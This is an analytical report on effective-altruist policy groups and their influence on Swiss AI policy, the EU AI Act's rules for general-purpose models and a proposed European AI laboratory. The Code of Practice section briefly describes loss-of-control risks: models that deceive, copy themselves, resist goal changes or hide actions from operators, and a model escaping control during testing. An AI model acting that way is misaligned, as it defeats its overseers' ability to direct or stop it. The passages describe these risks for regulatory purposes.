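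Counting the Simon Institute, three of the seven organizations are in Switzerland, a country of about nine million people. Effective altruism took hold early there. The Simon Institute's founders had started their Geneva group by 2015, and Lausanne had a community too. The two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, probably helped by supplying students who understood AI and biotechnology. Geneva also had the UN. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a grantmaker's report, much of the effective altruist work in the area revolved around the UN. The Geneva group had also introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, according to the report, and they typically left for organizations elsewhere.

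### From Geneva to London

CHERI began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* quotes its stated aim of helping students, researchers and professors produce "meaningful work" on reducing global catastrophic risks. Naomi Nederlof of the Geneva group planned the first summer programme, which offered up to ten students six weeks of research in 2021. It was meant for students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, but CHERI seems to have opened it to other Europeans as demand grew. When other summer programmes ran out of places and referred students to CHERI, it took four more and then had to find money to pay them.

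In 2023 the programme lasted eight weeks and took place in Geneva. CHERI (2023) particularly wanted fellows interested in governance, because it had close connections with policy organizations. EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* lists posts associated with the programme on how economists can help prevent pandemics, the ethics of aligning AI with human values, better decision-making in institutions, and the dangers of governing outer space badly. None of the titles mentions nuclear war or climate change, although CHERI's subject was global catastrophic risk in general.

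CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research in April 2024, explaining that its work was no longer confined to Switzerland (Pivotal Research, 2024). It moved the fellowship, but not the whole organization, to London. Nederlof became an adviser, and CHERI's programme director, Tobias Häberli, took over as co-director with Tilman Räuker. Fellows now worked on emerging technologies, specifically technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

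Pivotal moved mainly because Switzerland had comparatively few people working on catastrophic risk. One reader of the announcement objected that London already had similar projects, whereas mainland Europe had been more neglected. Pivotal largely agreed, but it had learned from running fellowships outside the established centres that they are a poor way to build a new centre, because they are seasonal and seldom keep people in a place for long. Graduates of a summer programme need employers nearby, and a few Swiss think tanks could hardly hire a new group every year.

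The fellowship has since grown. For summer 2026, Pivotal Research advertised a nine-week programme in London for about 25 fellows, who would meet weekly with an outside mentor and have support from a research manager. Strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, and about 90% of the previous cohort's extension requests succeeded. Pivotal describes the fellowship as a way to get more talented people working on AI. Posts by tobias h on the forum LessWrong announced a separate biology programme, the first "Frontier Biodefense Fellowship", in London from 3 August to 2 October 2026. They also announced 15 weeks of AI safety research starting in January.

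### Would the fellows have become researchers anyway?

By spring 2026, Pivotal counted 129 alumni from seven cohorts, three of which took place when it was called CHERI. Some alumni had gone on to the British government's AI institute, Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others had founded organizations or started doctorates at universities including Oxford, Stanford and EPFL. GCRI, an American institute for research on global catastrophic risk, lists Manon Gouiran as a collaborator. She took two psychology degrees in Geneva, was a CHERI fellow and became a research intern at the Swiss Center for Affective Sciences.

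These careers show that fellows can find work in the field, but not that the fellowship made the difference. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and people who can pass that selection might well have found another way in. Suppose 15 of 25 fellows go on to work on catastrophic risk, and 12 of 25 equally strong applicants who missed a place do the same. The programme would then have added three researchers, or fewer if some fellows took jobs that the other applicants would otherwise have got.

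Pivotal could make that comparison. A 3% acceptance rate for 25 places implies roughly 800 applicants, many of whom must have narrowly missed a place. Following those people for a few years would be much more informative than listing successful alumni.

The first summer gives mixed evidence about what would have happened without CHERI. The Long-Term Future Fund had doubted that many promising students at Swiss universities would miss out on a competing programme elsewhere, but the four extra students were ones the other programmes had no room for. The fund's later report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), also suggests there might be a shortage of places, because the Future of Humanity Institute had cancelled its summer programme. However, programmes elsewhere had referred these students, so they were already looking for a way into the field and CHERI did not introduce them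 to it, though it may have kept them there.

The fund was unsure how good the new programme was but expected some students to benefit from having a structured place to do research. The programme was also cheap, as the first grant of $34,064 came to about $3,400 a student. If one in ten students took up a research career they would otherwise have missed, the grant would have paid about $34,000 for each additional researcher. The real proportion is unknown and may be zero.

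Fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact. ERA, a similar fellowship in Cambridge, likewise said that its account of what former fellows were doing was not meant as proof of impact. Any effect on EU or UN policy is even less direct, because it depends on what former fellows later persuade their employers or governments to do.

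### Pour Demain's study of energy and health care

Pour Demain tries to reach policymakers more directly. David Marti, who leads its AI work, develops recommendations "in dialogue with science, politics, civil society and industry", according to his OECD profile, *David Marti*. He has a background in physics and data science, once worked at the Federal Office for the Environment, and belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. The OECD profile calls Pour Demain a Swiss think tank, while Weblaw's *David Marti* calls it a European one, which fits its additional work in Brussels on the EU's rules for the most capable AI models.

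The Swiss system gives a small think tank several ways to influence policy. Most members of the federal parliament have other jobs and little staff, so a well-prepared brief is useful to them. A member can submit a postulate, which asks the government to examine a question, or a motion, which instructs it to act if both chambers agree. Federal offices then do much of the detailed work, and it helps a former federal employee such as Marti to know how they operate.

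Pour Demain's largest Swiss study, from 2023, examines AI in critical infrastructure. Häberli, Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler wrote it. Häberli is presumably the Tobias Häberli who now co-directs Pivotal, which would be another sign of how small the Swiss network is.

Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland* draws on interviews with experts from 38 Swiss organizations. It predicts that energy companies and health care providers will adopt AI rapidly. The hoped-for benefits include more personalized treatment, less work for medical staff and a power grid that copes better with disruption. The experts were unsure who would be liable for an automated decision and worried about keeping AI systems fair, secure and under control. They also lacked evaluation schemes and certificates for AI like those common for other technologies in their industries.

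The last point has the clearest practical consequence. A hospital buying an X-ray machine can rely on an outside body having tested it against a standard. Without an equivalent for an AI system that reads the images, each hospital has to judge the product itself or trust the seller, and uncertainty about liability makes a mistake more costly. Certification would help with both problems, though a certificate is harder to keep valid for software that its maker keeps updating than for a machine.

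Interviews are a good way to find out what worries the people who will use a technology, but they cannot show how often AI systems fail. The study is also not really about catastrophic risk, since a failure of the Swiss grid would be a national emergency, well below any threshold for a global catastrophe. It is relevant to existential risk because outside testing and clear responsibility are also among the main proposals for controlling the most capable AI models, and officials may accept them more readily if they start with hospitals and power stations.

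### Biosecurity as a condition for growth

Pour Demain often works on biosecurity with partners. It joined RAND Europe, the Pandemic Action Network and IBBIS in producing the Centre for Future Generations' briefing *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*. The EU wants to make biotechnology faster and easier to develop in Europe, and the briefing argues that the EU can safeguard the gains only if it also pays more attention to biosecurity.

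The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the main biosecurity safeguards. Before filling an order, a manufacturer compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This delays legitimate laboratories only a little but forces anyone trying to assemble a pathogen to find a supplier that does not screen.

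Presenting biosecurity as a way to support growth gives officials who care mainly about competitiveness a reason to listen. Like Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention, this argument does not depend on valuing the far future. But officials who accept safeguards because they help industry may reject those that slow it down, as the most demanding measures against an engineered pandemic are likely to do.

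The partners also took this message to policymakers. IBBIS's *Security and Competitiveness in Biotech* reports on a roundtable at the European Parliament involving IBBIS, Pour Demain, RAND Europe and the Pandemic Action Network. IBBIS also reported that Pour Demain and the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health co-hosted a side event on the safety and security of AI in the life sciences at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Switzerland is to host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027, which could give Pour Demain a similar opportunity at home.

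In a joint reply to an EU consultation on internal security, Pour Demain's biosecurity lead, Laurent Bächler, and his co-signatories also asked that a new action plan on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats build on risk measures already in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. The request is specific enough to compare with a later text. The roundtable and the side event pass only the first step of the four-step test. Pour Demain had so many partners that even a clear success would be hard to credit to it alone.

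### Switzerland decides against copying the EU

Switzerland made its clearest decision on AI so far in February 2025, when the Federal Council, its seven-member government, chose to adopt the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU. According to *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, a briefing by the law firm Wenger Vieli, 57 states drew up the convention, which dates from 17 May 2024. The government decided against a comprehensive law modeled on the EU's AI Act and said it wanted to promote innovation, strengthen trust in AI and protect fundamental rights.

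Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025 (Kellerhals Carrard, *Künstliche Intelligenz*), but it will not be bound until parliament approves the convention and changes Swiss law where necessary. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an overview from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), the convention applies mainly to state bodies. The government wants to make the legal changes sector by sector as far as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

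Fact sheets from the Swiss Federal Administration describe the planned duties in more detail. The central one is an impact assessment for AI systems. For example, a cantonal hospital that wants software to decide which patients to see first might have to consult patients and outside experts, record the possible harms and how it will manage them, and test the system before first use and after any major change. A Council of Europe committee has written a guide to such assessments, called HUDERIA, but it is not binding.

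These duties would give public hospitals a procedure for judging an AI system, which is part of what Pour Demain's interviewees had found lacking. They would help private energy companies less, and an impact assessment neither certifies a product nor sets rules on liability. Marti has also co-written an article whose German title means roughly "Switzerland needs a clearer view of artificial intelligence", and the planned documentation would partly provide that view. The overlap is too general to count as evidence of influence, since prior assessment was already part of the convention that dozens of states had negotiated.

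The decision leaves a large gap on catastrophic risk. The AI Act places special duties on companies that develop the most capable models, whereas the Swiss plan concentrates on how public bodies use AI and how this affects people's rights. The convention also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, although an AI system might escape control while its developers are still testing it. The practical loss may be small, because the leading AI companies develop their models outside Switzerland and must follow the EU's rules to sell in the EU. Still, a Swiss group worried about these models has more to gain from working in Brussels than in Bern.

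The Federal Department of Justice and Police, working with the departments for infrastructure and foreign affairs, has until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law for consultation. Any person or organization can reply to a Swiss federal consultation, and the government publishes the replies. If Pour Demain proposes a specific provision and the government then adds it, the case could reach the third step of the test. After the consultation, both chambers of parliament must approve the law, and opponents can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The law is therefore unlikely to take effect before 2028.

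## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable AI models in the EU have had to test them for dangers to society as a whole. The AI Act requires this, although the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for such models. Three groups concerned with catastrophic risk pressed for the rules or worked on their details: Pour Demain and two American non-profits active in Brussels, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society. Dated drafts and position papers survive from most stages, so influence on the Act can be tested better than influence on the UN texts.

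### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment, and left most others almost unregulated. A language model that can write poems, debug software and answer medical questions has no single purpose, so it fell into no category. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares covering such models to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

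Under the proposed AI Act, a ten-person firm that built a recruitment tool on a large American model would have had to document training data it had never seen and vouch for a model it could not examine, while the American company had no duties. The Dutch group ALLAI made this argument in early 2022. ALLAI (2023) added that if fewer and fewer models inform more and more decisions, one model's errors and biases can spread through a whole society.

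### From exemption to compromise

In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft Act. It mostly confirmed that developers had no duties unless they sold a system for a use the law covered. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI objected that this did nothing about the systems' harms. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) argued that the law should regulate these systems directly.

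The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) points out that it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. It would also have exempted developers whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

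Parliament's June 2023 text went further, giving duties to the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says the aim was to catch problems early in development through more testing and documentation, whatever the final product.

That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and they wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) calls the second position a Big Tech talking point. Fortune (2023) suggested domestic motives. Germany's government championed the AI company Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, led lobbying for the French company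 Mistral. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued with Cédric O on X about whether former ministers should lobby on their old portfolios. The two explanations could both be true, because rules that spared Mistral would also have spared Google.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The deal placed light duties on providers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it became law that August.

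### What the law requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The ten-person firm in the example would still be responsible for its recruitment tool, but the American company would have to tell it what it needs to know about the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles: providing a model, fine-tuning it, integrating it into a product and using the product.

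A "systemic risk" comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread harm widely, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. Providers of models with such risk have four further duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
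4. Protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of pieces of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total would be 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

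The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class, for instance on the advice of its scientific experts (Fortune, 2025). This partly compensates for a fixed limit becoming less reliable as training methods improve. For the lighter duties, the Commission's guidelines set a much lower indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

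### The Code of Practice

The Act does not say which tests are good enough, so the AI Office organized the drafting of a Code of Practice that companies could follow to show compliance. Independent experts wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. According to a Commission announcement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), the experts planned to discuss the November 2024 first draft with around 1,000 stakeholders. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

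The safety chapter names four risks that a company must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes as possible sources. This is the closest any binding EU law or its official guidance comes to the existential-risk groups' central fear about AI.

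When a company prepares to release such a model, its safety framework must already define levels of risk and state which are unacceptable. The company tests whether the model can, for example, copy itself to another server or hide its actions from its operators, and compares the results with those levels. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold back the release. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas government institutes would decide under the treaty proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory.

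By August 2025, when the duties began to apply, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Critics said the Code was weakened during drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, argues that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting and won a much weaker text. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". The final Code partly restored that duty by requiring companies to look for systemic risks beyond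 the four they must always assess, but those four include none of the risks the members had raised.

The existential-risk groups' main concern therefore fared better in the negotiations than the human-rights groups' did. Their lobbying may have helped, but there are two simpler explanations. Bengio, who led the drafting group on technical measures against risk, already believed that loss of control mattered. Several leading companies also had safety policies covering weapons and cyberattacks, so rules on those subjects were less of a burden to them than new duties on discrimination or elections would have been.

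### What the groups did

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started first, with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its reply to the Commission's consultation asked for an assessment of all the uses of any system more general than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In March 2022, its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) listed general-purpose systems first among ten subjects, ahead of whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. Two months later, FLI offered lawmakers fully drafted articles to insert in the Act.

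The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept working on the Act after the deal. It advised the Commission to pay competitive salaries at the AI Office, appoint leaders who understood the risks, and borrow staff from industry and civil society (FLI, 2024). FLI also runs a widely used website on the Act, and its representatives met Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the original law, three times in February and March 2025. FLI states in Germany's lobby register that its aim for the Act is to regulate general-purpose models (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *EU-KI-Gesetz*, 2024).

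The Future Society was most visible in the final negotiations. On 27 September 2023 it published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint for putting general-purpose models in tiers with different duties. According to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which draws on the Transparency Register and Commission records, it then discussed the Act with commissioners' advisers on 6 October, 23 November and 30 November. On 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and national trade associations issued a joint statement against heavy rules for such models. The Future Society declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists. FLI supplied €365,000 of The Future Society's €1.99 million budget that year, so agreement between the two organizations should not be counted as independent support for a position.

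Pour Demain concentrated on the Code. Jimmy Farrell, its policy co-lead in Brussels, and FLI's Tekla Emborg wrote *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2024), a public guide to the Code's place in enforcing the Act, and have updated it since the Code's publication. On 6 March 2025 Pour Demain discussed the Code with the Irish member of Parliament Michael McNamara, according to *Michael McNamara* (2026), a page on MP of the Week, which copies official meeting records. The Code's third draft came out five days later, probably too soon for the conversation to have affected it. The site also lists Pour Demain as "not in register", but that label is unreliable because the site gives it to OpenAI for two of its three meetings with McNamara and lists OpenAI as registered for the other.

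The other two groups also commented on the Code. The Future Society published five recommendations for improving the third draft, and Uuk told PYMNTS in *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time* that the draft, due in mid-February, was running about a month late. All of this shows that the groups had access, which is the first step of the test.

### FLI's demands and the final text

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) documented its demands most fully, so they are the easiest to compare with the law. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) contains the earlier demands, and a paper by its policy staff, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *AI Act Trilogue* contains the later ones.

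| FLI's demand | The AI Act as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default (2022) | A separate chapter of duties for its providers | Adopted |
| No escape for developers whose instructions exclude high-risk uses (2023) | No such exemption from the duties on models | Adopted |
| An independent EU body for AI (2023) | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly adopted |
| Advance information on planned releases (2023) | Notice to the Commission within two weeks once a provider knows a model will pass the threshold | Partly adopted |
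| Checks on customers and how they use the model (2023) | Nothing | Not adopted |
| A check by an outside body before release (2022 and 2023) | Providers evaluate their own models | Not adopted |

The last demand, for outside review, is the most concrete. FLI's draft article of May 2022 would have required a "notified body", an accredited outside tester, to examine a provider's technical documentation and quality controls before the provider could sell a model. The Council chose self-assessment instead. Brakel and Uuk argued for outside review again in July 2023, saying that trusting private corporations to police themselves would not protect people. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the need for independent audits. The final Act requires providers to "perform model evaluation" but gives no outside body the power to refuse approval.

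The Code restored part of the demand. Signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable after a proper search. But the company chooses the evaluators and makes the final decision, whereas an accredited body could have kept the model off the market.

The best evidence of FLI's influence is in the definition of general-purpose AI, although FLI also took some wording from an EU draft. The list of functions in FLI's 2022 draft, from speech recognition to translation, was already in the Slovenian text. The Council kept that list in its own definition, which AlgorithmWatch, a rights group in Berlin, quotes in its demand for regulation. In a later 2022 paper, FLI's researchers Carlos Gutierrez, Uuk and three co-authors instead defined a general-purpose system by its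 ability to do "a range of distinct tasks", including some for which nobody had "intentionally and specifically" trained it. Parliament's text of June 2023 described a system adaptable to uses for which it was not "intentionally and specifically designed", and the shared phrase is unusual enough that it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The adopted Act drops the phrase but defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", so the definition only just reaches the third step. The definition affects which models the law covers, but the decision to cover such models at all mattered more.

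The two tiers are harder to credit to FLI. Brakel and Uuk opposed separate classes of general-purpose AI because developers might change how they sold a system to escape the stricter class. The classes they had in mind were models that others build on and models sold directly. The final law instead divides models by capability, which is closer to The Future Society's blueprint. Neither FLI paper proposed a limit on computing power.

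### Who else asked

Many people with no particular interest in extinction also wanted this gap closed. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had proposed a version of FLI's first recommendation in an early draft opinion. A week before ChatGPT's release, Mozilla (2022) warned that the definitions then under discussion would also cover ordinary cloud services, such as those that recognize objects in pictures. It feared that small companies adapting these products would bear the cost of compliance.

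In April 2023 researchers led by the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, published a brief with more than 50 signatories, arguing that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the law should cover a range of technologies. One signatory, Meredith Whittaker, told TIME that leaving out general-purpose AI would exempt the companies that make the most important choices about how models work and whom they serve. Google and Microsoft wanted to regulate only the risky uses. AI Now was concerned about corporate power and harm already under way, but its request in Brussels overlapped heavily with FLI's.

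The timing also favours ChatGPT as an explanation. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* reported that both Parliament and the Council had postponed the question after an industry lobbying campaign. By June, Parliament had adopted a full set of duties. FLI had been making the same argument since 2021, so the arrival of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users, explains the speed of the change better than FLI's lobbying does.

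The passages on control are more distinctive, because AI Now and Mozilla were not asking for them. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mentions models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted words come from the declaration that governments and the EU signed at the British AI summit in November 2023, a month before the deal. Existential-risk researchers had helped bring the subject to that summit. The recital is therefore good evidence that the field as a whole influenced the Act, but not that any of the three groups in Brussels did.

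The groups may still have mattered. When lawmakers suddenly wanted rules in 2023, FLI could hand them definitions and articles it had been refining for two years. Without FLI, Parliament would probably still have regulated these models, but perhaps with a less careful definition of them.

### Did alarm produce bad rules?

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal at the Commission, thinks lawmakers panicked. In September 2025 he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that they had rushed new sections into a law whose structure was already complete, and that the EU should halt the law and, if it needed one at all, write a better one. Fredrik Erixon of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, reported the interview. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, he argues that the problem goes deeper than the general-purpose rules, because the EU never worked out how its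 many data laws operate together. He accepts two arguments for a pause: companies do not know what the rules require, and Europe needs time to catch up in AI. But he thinks a year or two would be too short, and that delay alone would not improve anything.

Mazzini is partly right about the haste. Negotiators settled the systemic-risk tier and the 10^25 threshold within a few weeks in late 2023, and the Commission then needed a Code to specify what the duties meant in practice. But the negotiators were short of time because they had postponed a known problem. The general-purpose question was two years old by then, and the Council had finished most of its text before ChatGPT existed.

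Defenders also argue that waiting would not have been safer. Brakel and Uuk argued in 2023 that leaving the rules to later Commission acts would delay them beyond the two-year deadline for putting the law into effect, while the technology spread. They compared AI with aviation, a heavily regulated industry in which the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 and passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. The comparison shows that a strictly regulated industry can grow, but it is weaker evidence about a young technology, since aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from. Gstrein and his co-authors see the Act as a shift from reacting to technology to anticipating it, but think its success depends on enforcement.

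AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) raises a different objection to the groups' influence. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that attention to "superintelligence" weakens efforts to govern existing models. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the Act itself, because the Act's duties depend on present models and not on any forecast of superintelligence. It applies more to the Code's choice of four risks.

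### The amendments and enforcement since August 2026

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reported that this law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the general-purpose rules, although some in industry had wanted it to. A March 2026 submission in the Bundestag Lobbyregister contains a request for the EU to pause "the full AI framework", including the rules for general-purpose models.

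The Future Society discussed the amendments with Benifei on 13 January 2026, two weeks before he became a shadow rapporteur for them, according to MP of the Week's *Brando Benifei* (2026). As one of Parliament's rapporteurs, McNamara declared 19 meetings on the amendments between February and April, including with OpenAI, IBM and Mastercard. No entry names Pour Demain, FLI or The Future Society, though one gives no name.

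These records do not show what the groups asked for. Their earlier positions suggest they favoured keeping the general-purpose rules on schedule, since FLI had opposed deferring them in 2023 and The Future Society had supported the Act's approval. The outcome suited them, but the rules were already more likely to stay on schedule because the Commission had proposed delaying only other parts of the Act.

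The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, and order providers to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

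The early stages of enforcement are mostly confidential. The AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue" with a company and then send a formal request for information, and the Act does not oblige it to announce either. A lack of public cases in the first months is therefore weak evidence of how strict the office is.

Much of the enforcement will depend on the officials who read the companies' safety reports. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (March 2026), the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote that many staff in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe has growing influence there. Bertuzzi contrasts this focus with a tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights. The office has to decide which reports to question first, and staff who share FLI's and Pour Demain's view of the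 danger could affect that choice without any meeting appearing in a register. The links do not show that anyone takes instructions from either group, and officials who prioritise loss of control are acting on a risk that the Code names.

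## The Centre for Future Generations and the plan for a European AI laboratory

The AI Act regulates the companies that build the most capable models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed that Europe build such models itself, in a public laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

The Centre for Future Generations began in 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations and set up its headquarters in Brussels in 2023. According to its website, it has nearly 30 experts and fellows and works on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Thomas Lingard, who used to run sustainability at Unilever, has led the organization since March 2025.

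Much of the Centre for Future Generations' work has little to do with extinction. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a survey of 271 neurotechnology companies, some of which sell brain-sensing wearables as wellness gadgets that fall outside medical rules. The centre is also working with the University of Leeds and the OECD on how governments might control attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

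### Starting from technologies

The Centre for Future Generations starts with a technology and asks what governments should do about it, including how to benefit from it, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory looks for possible causes of human extinction. The Centre chooses technologies that could affect the whole world, are developing at an accelerating pace and lack clear rules. Neurotechnology meets these criteria, even though the loss of mental privacy it could cause would not threaten humanity's survival.

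This framing has a practical advantage, since the Simon Institute found that some officials disliked talk of extinction. Despite the centre's name, most of its arguments also concern people alive today. But officials may not be able to tell whether a recommendation is meant to prevent a catastrophe or to help the economy. The centre presents its proposed AI laboratory as a way to do both.

### What the laboratory would cost

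Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the idea prominent in July 2024. She promised to propose a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources", as European countries had done at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva (The Next Web, 2024). On 4 September, the centre launched its first report on a "CERN for AI" with a press release titled *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path to global leadership* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024).

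*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) describes the problem as partly one of scale. The EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, most of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Juijn and colleagues wanted enough computing power to match the leading companies by 2026.

| Item | Main assumption | Cost over three years |
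|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 Nvidia "superchips" at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | 43% on top of the price of the chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |

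The total is €31.5 billion. The stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion for energy and €5.6 billion for connections. Both differ from the listed figures, but the differences roughly cancel out.

### How it would work

A second report, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, followed in January 2025. Its proposed research model is based on that of ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA-style agencies give a few programme directors money, an ambitious goal and unusual freedom for five to seven years.

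A researcher who wanted to trace how a language model arrives at its answers, for example, would have three months to refine her plan and defend it before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. If they approved it, she could give grants to universities across Europe and use the laboratory's computers. A programme on cyber defence might also help attackers, so an in-house team would run it under tight security. The centre expects most programmes to fail and thinks the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only one in ten met its goal.

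National political representatives would sit on the governing board and set strategy, while the laboratory's managers would make day-to-day decisions. Two independent expert boards would advise on whether the research was keeping to the laboratory's mission and on when to scale up or release a model. Companies could advise the laboratory but would have no part in governing it. The founding members would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries. Later members could join fully, with votes and access to sensitive work, or partially, with access only to non-sensitive work.

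Access to the models would also depend on how dangerous they are. The laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to use. It would license riskier ones to vetted companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, letting customers use them only remotely.

Security is a weak point in this plan. Juijn and colleagues propose a lower tier for open research and an upper tier for sensitive work, using a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND. The upper tier would start at levels three and four, which are meant to stop attackers with budgets of up to about $10 million. Only level five is meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, which have budgets of around $1 billion. A laboratory with models that could help design weapons would attract such operations, and Juijn and colleagues accept that it might need level five later.

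The centre favours setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that public and private partners can fund together. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking behind the EU's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But the AI laboratory would need 3,000 staff, and auditors found that EuroHPC had recruited only 36 by the end of 2023, partly because specialists were hard to find.

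### Why build powerful models to make AI safer?

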